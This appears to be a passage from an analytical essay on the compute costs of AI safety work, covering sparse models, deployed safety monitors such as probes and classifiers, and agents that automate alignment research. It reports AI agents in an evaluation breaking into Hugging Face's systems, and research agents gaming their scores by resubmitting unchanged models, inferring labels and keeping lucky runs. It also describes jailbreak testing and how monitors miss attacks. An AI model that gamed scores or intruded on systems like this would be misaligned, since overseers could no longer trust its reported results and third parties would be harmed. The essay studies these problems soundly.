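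A matrix with 99 percent zeros fits this pattern almost unchanged, but gains no more than a matrix with 50 percent, because the chip still processes two weights from every group of four. About 98 percent of the weights it processes are zeros.

Mixture-of-experts models use a much coarser pattern of sparsity, in which each token skips whole experts and the experts it uses are dense. But according to work reviewed in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), this kind of sparsity doesn't make the neurons inside an expert any easier to interpret.

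### What a perfect chip would save

If a chip could skip every zero without overhead, running a finished model with 1 percent nonzero weights would take 1 percent of the arithmetic, but training it would still take about half.

One reason is that for much of its training the model has far more nonzero weights than it has at the end. If the share of nonzero weights falls steadily from 100 to 1 percent over the first half of training, it averages 26 percent over the whole run. Gao and colleagues extended this decline to 80 percent of training for their largest and sparsest models.

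The other reason is that only two of the three large multiplications in a training step, the forward pass and the gradients for the layer's inputs, use the sparse weights. The third computes the gradients for the weights by multiplying activations by gradients, which are much less sparse. The software must compute the full result to determine which zero weights should become nonzero again.

| Training method on a chip that skips every zero | Arithmetic left | Largest saving |
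|---|---|---|
| As published | 50% | 2 times |
| Weights become sparse almost at once | 34% | 3 times |
| Full weight gradients only every 100th step | 26% | 4 times |
| Both changes | 1.3% | 75 times |

So neither better hardware nor better training methods would be enough alone. Gao and colleagues mention both changes in the table. They found that a slow transition helps substantially, but that much faster ones can reach a similar final loss. They suggest recalculating less often which weights to keep, but don't report a test of this.

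Memory is a similar problem, because the optimiser keeps running averages for zero weights too. When Gao and colleagues discarded most of these averages, the models trained noticeably worse. The software could also have been faster, but the team left out some improvements that would have made the code harder to change between experiments.

Gao and colleagues argue that no chip could make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because wiring that can connect any weight to any arithmetic circuit takes up space. That is a good reason to expect fewer operations per second from a given area of silicon. But a chip running at a twentieth of the usual speed would still finish sooner if it could skip 99 percent of the work. The argument therefore rules out equal speed per operation, but it is weaker evidence about how much of sparse models' inefficiency a specialised chip could remove.

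### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas sometimes succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Hardware can also make a good idea look like a failure. Hooker expects specialised chips to make this worse by raising the cost of working on anything they weren't designed for. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that the effect can speed up progress, because researchers concentrate on what already runs well.

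*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that when training text was limited, sparse models matched dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training FLOPs. However, using fewer FLOPs doesn't necessarily mean training took less time, and the study chose the level of sparsity to save the most compute, not to make the models easier to interpret.

The training method accounts for the rest of the handicap. By the estimate above, a perfect chip would only halve the arithmetic of the published recipe. Some design choices that help interpretation, such as attention heads only 16 numbers wide, also waste hardware. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, so the idea has received attention, but it still lacks a test at a larger scale.

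*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies to Hooker that researchers can influence hardware too, for example by writing software for sparse models, which creates a market for chips that run them. In a collaboration between Sakana AI and NVIDIA, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues wrote GPU software for irregular zeros in the feedforward layers, or MLPs (*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, 2026). Sakana AI says that over 95 percent of the neurons in these layers are inactive for any given word, and recommends reshaping the sparsity to suit the GPU. However, these zeros are in the activations rather than the weights, and the aim is speed. Faster models have many more buyers than interpretable ones, so chip makers have little commercial reason to support scattered zeros in the weights.

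### Whether small models are enough

Gao and colleagues don't expect to train an interpretable frontier model this way. They propose a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, hoping that circuits found in them also occur in larger dense models. If the largest took 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute, it would need roughly 10 to 100 times as much arithmetic as Beam. This estimate is probably too high, since developers can now reach GPT-3's level with much less compute than in 2020, but the project would still be expensive.

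The evidence that sparse and dense models share circuits is limited. Both kinds of model predict the same tokens poorly and make the bracket mistake, but similar behaviour doesn't prove that their internal computation is similar.

Even without this assumption, small models can be useful for testing other tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active at a time. Because the true units are known, they could check how well other methods recover them. A transcoder's features matched the neurons' outputs with an average similarity of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match), while an SAE's reached 0.47. Making activations sparse may also take less compute than making weights sparse. This model's MLPs were eight times as wide as those of a dense model with the same loss, far less than a factor of 100, but the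 comparison was at a very small scale.

Another option is to link a sparse model to a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. The training rewards accurate translation, as well as good predictions when either model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest. In a pair of four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A second edit had a weaker effect.

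Bridges save compute only if the sparse model covers a small part of what the dense one does, and Gao and colleagues suggest deception or refusal as candidates. Deeper models also require more compute. Testing a handover at every layer adds about half as many passes through each model as there are layers, or around 63 for a model with 126 layers, like Llama 3.1 405B, unless training samples only some of the handovers.

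Researchers can also start from a finished dense model. Yan and colleagues replaced each weight matrix in GPT-2 Small with the product of two sparse ones, then adjusted the remaining weights. This took 20.6 million tokens and reached a loss of 3.44. A model trained as sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, used 2.9 billion tokens and reached 3.45. The method therefore needs far fewer tokens if the dense model already exists, but only about 68 percent of the weights were zero, compared with 99 percent in Gao and colleagues' work. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a 27-billion-parameter model, but replaced only one of its matrices.

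*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) keeps the weights dense but reduces the number of connections that attention makes between tokens. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, about 0.4 percent of these connections were enough to keep the original loss. But on two tasks in GPT-2, only 40 to 50 percent of the most important attention heads were the same before and after the conversion. An explanation of the converted model may therefore not apply to the original, so a developer relying on that explanation would have to deploy the converted model.

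Sparse models may not be necessary for finding small circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits through the ordinary neurons of dense models, with no extra training. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

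## Safety monitors on deployed models

A monitor on a deployed model has to run for as long as people use the model, whereas an interpretability study ends when the researchers have their results. Developers mainly choose among three kinds of monitor. A classifier is a separate model, usually smaller than the one it monitors, that scores requests or answers for harmful content. A reasoning monitor is a language model that reads the intermediate steps another model writes before it answers or acts. A probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed, so it doesn't need a second language model.

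### What each kind adds

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the products. With 8,192 activations, this takes 16,384 FLOPs per token. A forward pass of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion, or 8.5 million times as many. A probe that reads all 80 layers of such a model still needs only 1.3 million FLOPs per token. The probe is memory-bound because it uses each activation only once, but it moves very little data.

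Classifiers and reasoning monitors require running a whole separate model. A monitor with 7 billion parameters does 14 billion FLOPs for each token it reads, a tenth of what a monitored model with 70 billion parameters does per token. It can use less than a tenth as much chip time, because it reads finished text in parallel (prefill) while the monitored model generates tokens one at a time (decode).

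The table gives the chip time for a trillion tokens of answers. It assumes the eight-H100 service from the decode case, with 64 users and 4,000-token contexts, and monitors that reach 40 percent of peak when processing input.

| Task | FLOPs per token | H100-hours | Share of serving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 140 billion | 200,000 | – |
| Linear probe on one layer | 16,384 | 1.4 | under 0.001% |
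| 7-billion monitor, reads finished answers | 14 billion | 9,800 | 5% |
| The same, but also writes 500 tokens for every 10,000 it reads | 14.7 billion | 17,000 | 9% |
| 7-billion monitor, checks each token as it appears | 14 billion | 53,000 | 26% |
| 70-billion monitor, reads finished answers | 140 billion | 98,000 | 49% |

Having the monitor write short explanations adds 5 percent to its arithmetic but about 74 percent to its chip time, because it has to generate them in decode. Checking every token as it appears takes even more chip time, because the monitor reloads its weights and its own KV cache for each new token. The cache doesn't shrink in proportion to the model: with 32 layers and key-value heads like those of the larger model, the monitor's cache takes 0.13 megabytes per token, 40 percent as much as the larger model's. If the monitor instead waits for 16 new tokens and reads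 them together, its share of serving time falls back to between 5 and 7 percent.

Prompts are different because both models process them in prefill, so a monitor a tenth of the size adds the full 10 percent to the compute used on them. The monitor also has to keep its cache between messages. Otherwise it would reprocess the whole conversation at every turn, and 20 turns of 500 tokens would require it to read 105,000 tokens instead of 10,000.

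### Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, guarded Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers made from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. One classifier checked prompts, and the other scored the answer at every token and could cut it off. Language models wrote the training examples to fit a constitution, which is a list of permitted and forbidden content. In this test, the forbidden content was information about chemical weapons.

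Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, based on costs per token and a sample of real traffic, and assuming efficient software. The guarded system blocked 95 percent of 5,681 attempts to extract forbidden information that used techniques absent from the training examples. Without the classifiers, the model blocked 14 percent. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 customer conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.55 points. In a separate test of five classifier sizes, bigger classifiers caught more attacks, so a developer can improve detection by using more compute.

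A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared that design with three newer ones in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They paid testers to look for weaknesses, and counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows compute relative to the older design, which is set at 100.

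| Design | Relative cost | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

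Reading the answer together with the prompt improved detection but used more compute, because a Haiku-sized model now had to check the answers too. The two-classifier cascade reduced relative compute use from 150 to 27.8. Most of that reduction came from a newer model and a more efficient way of running it, which together cut the larger classifier's compute use to about a third. The rest came from having the small classifier screen everything and send only about 10 percent of traffic to the larger one. Since the small classifier only passes on suspicious conversations, its false alarms use some compute but don't lead directly to refusals.

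The design that uses the least compute replaces the small classifier with a linear probe that reads every layer of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system smooths the probe's scores with a running average, which requires storing only one number per conversation. During a month of background testing, the probe sent 5.5 percent of customer traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted average of both scores decided the outcome.

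Cunningham and colleagues report that using a probe reduces compute eightfold compared with the two-classifier cascade. The larger classifier in the cascade used about three times as much compute per token as the small one. If the small one uses 100 units on all traffic, the larger one uses 30 on a tenth of it, so the small one accounts for 77 percent of the total, as they also report. With a probe that uses almost no compute and 5.5 percent of traffic going to the larger classifier, the total drops from 130 units to 16.5.

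The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the compute the older safeguard used. If the older safeguard added about 23.7 percent to inference compute, as in the 2025 system, the new one adds about 0.8 percent. The conversion is rough because the classifiers and the models they guarded differed between the two papers.

The evidence that the newer design detects attacks better is weaker than the evidence that it uses less compute. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the older design's rate, so the difference could be partly luck. The testers' bounties and questions also changed between designs. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. These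 rates include justified refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower.

Besides saving compute, probes can improve a monitor's performance. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Its mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's than two classifiers' mistakes did with each other, so combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone.

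### Probes on Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, which look much like harmless cybersecurity requests. The probes used activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They cost over 10,000 times less to run than language models given the same prompts and instructions for classifying them.

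| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attack prompts missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
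| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The chosen probe did better than Flash on one of three further sets of attacks and worse on the other two. In its worst result, it missed 42 percent of attacks, compared with 21 percent for Flash. Kramár and colleagues report an average error of 2.64 percent for the probe and 2.04 percent for Flash, with wide error bars. The average weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it reflects how well a monitor avoids false alarms more than how well it catches attacks.

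Even a low rate of false alarms can be too high when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, then in a million prompts the chosen probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Nearly 99 percent of its alarms would be false, so the probe is better suited to selecting prompts for a closer look than to refusing them by itself.

Kramár and colleagues therefore let the probe decide clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Flash. This combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Its error was lowest when Flash handled about 8 percent of the prompts. The test sets contained far more attacks than normal traffic does, so the share of uncertain cases could be quite different in deployment. The results informed the probes Google has since deployed on Gemini, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for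 live traffic.

An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, which might seem to require a KV cache. It doesn't, because the probe compares every token with the same learned query. The software can keep a running average and update it as each token arrives:

new average = old average + β × (new token's value − old average)

Here β is the new token's weight divided by the sum of all weights so far. Each attention head requires storing only two numbers, however long the conversation gets.

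Long prompts become a hardware problem when a monitor is trained. For a model 8,192 numbers wide, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take about 16 gigabytes in 2-byte numbers, so five such prompts would exceed an H100's memory. The activations in Kramár and colleagues' long training set didn't fit in their TPUs' HBM, so the software had to keep swapping data in and out, which made training 22 times as expensive as on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues avoided most of that cost with monitors that score single tokens or short stretches of text and keep the highest score. What these monitors learned from short prompts carried over to long ones.

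They also recommend storing activations on disk, as in Gemma Scope, because a single layer takes up little space and this would let them try new probe designs quickly. Cunningham and colleagues read every layer, so they recompute activations during training instead. A probe depends on one model's activations, so a developer has to train a new probe for each new model. A separate classifier can guard several models and run on different chips.

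### Reading the model's reasoning

Probes and classifiers need examples of the behaviour they should detect. A reasoning monitor can work from written instructions, so it is better suited to the varied ways an AI agent might misuse tools such as a browser or a command line. The monitor can also be weaker than the model it monitors. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to catch the stronger o3-mini cheating on programming tasks. In later tests by OpenAI, monitors that read the reasoning detected far more in almost every setting than those that saw only actions and final answers.

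OpenAI greatly expanded this kind of monitoring after July 2026, when agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring every workload that connects a model to tools. The monitors check for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage and attempts to bypass security, and the system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. OpenAI judges in hindsight that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the report gives no false alarm rate.

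In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring during training. The monitoring uses "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It covers all training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all inference with Astra, a more capable model. OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, so the figure can't be converted into a share of the company's total compute.

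If the monitor reads every token once and writes nothing, 20 percent of the FLOPs is enough to run a model a fifth the size of the one it monitors. If OpenAI measures chip time instead of FLOPs, the monitor could be larger, perhaps two fifths of the size under the assumptions of the first table. A monitor that writes explanations would have to be smaller. OpenAI's monitors also have more time than Anthropic's classifiers, which must stop an answer while the user is reading it. A monitor that has minutes to work can collect long stretches of reasoning and read them together in prefill.

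During reinforcement learning, a monitor would check the stage in which the model generates its answers, which took 72 percent of the time in the training run that Iso and colleagues measured. A monitor that used 20 percent as much chip time as that stage would have added about 14 percent to the chip time of each step. The increase in a laboratory's whole training budget would be smaller, because a model uses no tools during pretraining and so would not need monitoring then.

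OpenAI's tests suggest that monitoring can also increase compute use indirectly, an effect OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor. But a developer who chooses the smaller model for that reason needs more inference compute overall, plus compute for a monitor to read the extra tokens.

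### A cost of serving or safety research

Most of a monitor's compute goes into running it. By the 6-FLOP rule, fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter monitor from the first table on a billion tokens takes about 30 H100-hours at 40 percent of peak. Reading a trillion tokens of answers takes 9,800 H100-hours, and reading ten trillion takes 98,000. A developer can make the monitor more efficient or check less of the traffic, but otherwise the compute needed rises in proportion to traffic.

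There are reasons to count this as safety research, because monitors make harm less likely and the cases they catch show researchers how models misbehave. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the 20 percent reflects internal research and that customers won't pay for it, The Next Web reports. However, most of the monitoring that OpenAI describes protects training and evaluation runs. If those runs are meant to produce a stronger model, monitoring them is part of developing that model safely, and the chips it uses aren't available for safety experiments.

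Counting monitors as research can also make a laboratory's safety share misleading. A laboratory might have 40 units of research compute and use 4 of them for safety research, a share of 10 percent. It uses another 60 units to serve customers and 3 to monitor that traffic. If it counts the monitors as safety research, the share becomes 7 out of 43, or 16 percent. If customer traffic then doubles, and monitoring with it, the share rises to 10 out of 46, or 22 percent, even though the laboratory is doing no more safety research than before.

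It is more informative to count designing, training and testing a monitor as safety research, and running it as part of whatever it protects. For Kramár and colleagues, safety research would include training each main probe design from 100 random starting points and automatically searching through about 2,500 designs. Checking Gemini users' prompts would count as serving, and monitoring a capability training run would count as capability research. Some work would still be hard to classify, such as a monitored evaluation that measures both a model's capabilities and its misbehavior.

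The budgets for safety research and for serving models still affect each other. Research by Cunningham and colleagues cut the compute needed to run Anthropic's safeguard by a factor of about 28, and the saving grows with traffic. But the saved compute goes to the serving budget, and safety researchers get more only if the company decides to give it to them.

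## AI agents that do alignment research

A safety team with spare chips still needs people to plan and run experiments. AI agents, which are language models that write code and use software tools over many steps, could do some of that work, and a laboratory with more chips can run more of them. Anthropic tested such agents twice in 2026 on alignment research, the part of safety research aimed at making models behave as their developers intend.

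### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment imitates a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves, with a weak model playing the part of the people. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The student had to learn this from the teacher's imperfect labels. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

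(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student would reach 80 percent with correct labels, the student recovers three quarters of the gap if it reaches 75 percent with the teacher's labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and recovered 97 percent. They proposed methods, trained models, and shared results and code with each other. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Anthropic says this covered tokens and model training. It doesn't include the staff time spent building the test environment.

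On a rough estimate, the agents cost about as much as the two researchers but worked seven times as long. If each researcher worked eight hours a day, together they spent 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its second experiment, their time would have cost $16,800.

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could partly use the test set for practice. Some trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues chose the chat task for the main result because it was resistant to such tricks. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked only on mathematics. But when the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the gain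 was only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they failed to get a strong enough signal from the model, and that the method itself may be sound.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a wider range of problems, covering ten alignment failures (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). The failures were deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in documents, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

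For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours looking for better ways to train a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt could use one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, for about 30 minutes of training. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the outputs of a stronger model. The score for each benchmark was the share of the safety gap closed:

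(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks per failure by taking the geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a single benchmark without improvement reduces the combined score to zero. They also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

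The top-scoring methods improved results for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. They add that researchers at frontier laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

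On deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20 percent. However, the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best of the researchers' proposals.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had been searching for solutions that scored well on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten failures. The result therefore doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's full alignment training.

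### People or chips

Wen and colleagues write that a shortage of researchers holds back alignment work, because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If so, extra chips alone would help little. But Wen and colleagues also describe their agents as a way to turn compute into alignment progress, and suggest that thousands of agents could in principle do months of human research in hours.

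The August experiment suggests that people are scarcer than compute, at least for small experiments. Five agents working for 48 hours make 240 agent-hours, which cost $960 at Chen and colleagues' figure of $4 an hour for inference. The 150 training runs take 75 GPU-hours, or $225 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. The total of $1,185 is about what one researcher costs for eight hours. It leaves out evaluation, the monitors, and the people who chose and checked the benchmarks, but even several times that amount would be little for a frontier laboratory. Finding someone to run 150 experiments is harder, and here the agents did that work.

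It is less clear that safety research also lacks good ideas. In August, 30 agent runs that each started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs that chose their own direction. The agents weren't especially inventive either. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used variants of one published technique. Their advantage may have come mainly from testing and adjusting familiar methods many times, which the people had no chance to do. In April, though, agents given different research directions improved faster and scored higher than agents given none, which soon converged on a few approaches.

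If agents take over more of the experiments, Wen and colleagues expect the main limit to become designing good evaluations, which still requires people. Chips would also matter more. At April's rate, running a thousand agents around the clock for a year would cost about $193 million and take up chips that could otherwise be used to serve customers or train stronger models.

### How far labour can replace compute

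Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ percent more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for combining the two. With equal weights, it is

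research effort = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of agents and compute for experiments, which gives a research effort of 1, and then adds only agents.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
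| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none |

When σ is below 1, compute eventually becomes a bottleneck no matter how many agents the laboratory adds. When σ is 1 or more, extra labour keeps helping.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two incompatible estimates. Measuring compute in the usual way gave 2.58, because compute became much cheaper relative to wages and the companies used far more of it per employee. Measuring it by the number of experiments the companies could run at the size of their largest models gave −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Frontier models grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper.

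The data are too weak to decide between the two, because there are only 27 observations and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A constant error in that ratio wouldn't change σ, but a ratio that shifted over the years would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs 10 percent. The two estimates may use different definitions, but the gap between them shows that outsiders know little about the ratio.

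Other evidence suggests a bottleneck but does not measure it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, and that a value this low would make progress driven by software alone fizzle out. Epoch AI adds that it knows of no good estimate for AI research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which is based on interviews with AI researchers, describes compute for experiments as a likely bottleneck, although AI labour could learn more from the same compute by designing better or smaller experiments.

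The 2026 papers don't settle the disagreement. Cunningham, Althoff and their co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and ask laboratories to publish how much compute they use for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity between 0 and 1, but this elasticity is between different research tasks, and its model omits experimental compute.

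All these figures concern AI research in general. For safety research, a lot depends on whether results from small experiments hold for frontier models. If a method that works on a 2-billion-parameter model also works on a frontier model, agents can make progress with little compute for experiments, and σ for frontier-sized experiments hardly matters. The August methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, but frontier models are much larger still. The April method that the team tried on Sonnet 4 gave no clear benefit.

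### Scoring safety work

Agents can only search this way if a computer can score their attempts. Some safety research meets that condition as well as capability research does, since public benchmarks exist for all ten of the August failures. Capability research also varies in how easy it is to score. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making inference faster, and less with new model architectures.

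Safety research probably has a larger share of tasks that are hard to score than capability research does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that automation may speed up safety research less because safety is harder to measure, particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are too vague to supervise reliably. Even without trying to deceive anyone, agents could then produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, leading a developer to conclude wrongly that its next model was safe.

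The August experiment avoided most of these difficulties by using failures that researchers already knew how to measure, but Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues also expect feedback to become slower, because some serious failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

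### Which hardware the agents need

An agent generates its plans and code during decode, so long contexts make it expensive to run. Chen and colleagues started a fresh session for every attempt and passed results between sessions in a memory file, so the context did not keep growing over a 48-hour search.

By the estimate above, inference for the August agents cost about four times as much as training. Training also took only half an hour of the 1.6 agent-hours available per attempt in a full 48-hour search with 150 attempts. In April, training probably cost more than inference. If inference cost about $4 an hour then too, training accounted for over 80 percent of the $22.

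With larger models, memory capacity becomes a problem before arithmetic does. Suppose an agent fine-tunes a model the size of Beam on 2,400 examples of 1,000 tokens each. By the 6-FLOP rule, the arithmetic would take a single H100 about 14 minutes at 40 percent of peak. But with Beam's training recipe, the weights and optimiser data would fill the memory of 88 H100s. Training only a small set of added weights would avoid most of this memory use, but the model's own weights would still fill 13 H100s.

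Testing for rare failures requires a lot of decoding. To be 95 percent confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, a researcher needs about 30,000 tests with no failures. If each test produces 10,000 tokens, checking one method takes roughly 60 H100-hours with a 70-billion-parameter model served to 64 users at a time, as in the earlier example. Checking 150 methods would take about 9,000 H100-hours, compared with the 75 GPU-hours that training took in August.

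## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI planned to automate alignment research nearly three years before Anthropic's experiments, and it promised the compute in advance. *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The Superalignment team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one and run it on vast amounts of compute.

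### The wording of July 2023

Sutskever and Leike stated the pledge twice. In the opening paragraph, they introduced the team and wrote that OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for superintelligence alignment and said they expected many teams to contribute.

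Even in 2023, it was unclear whether the compute belonged to the new team. In a podcast interview that month, AXRP's *24* (2023), Leike said it was for the team's effort or for alignment more widely. Neither version covered everything a company might call safety, since Sutskever and Leike described the team's research as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of ChatGPT.

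The schedule was just as unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation for Fortune, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table applies these schedules to the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2023, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s.

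| Schedule | Share of the 2023 stock in the first year | H100-hours over four years | Value at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 722 million | $1.4 billion |
| 5% every year | 5% | 181 million | $0.4 billion |
| 1–2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1–2% | 181 million | $0.4 billion |

Even the smaller total is large for research. Training SAEs for every layer of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 1 million H100-hours, according to the estimate in the Gemma Scope case.

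The pledge covered a share of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, and many readers missed this limit. A South China Morning Post headline, for example, said the project would take a fifth of OpenAI's compute. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received.

### Refused requests

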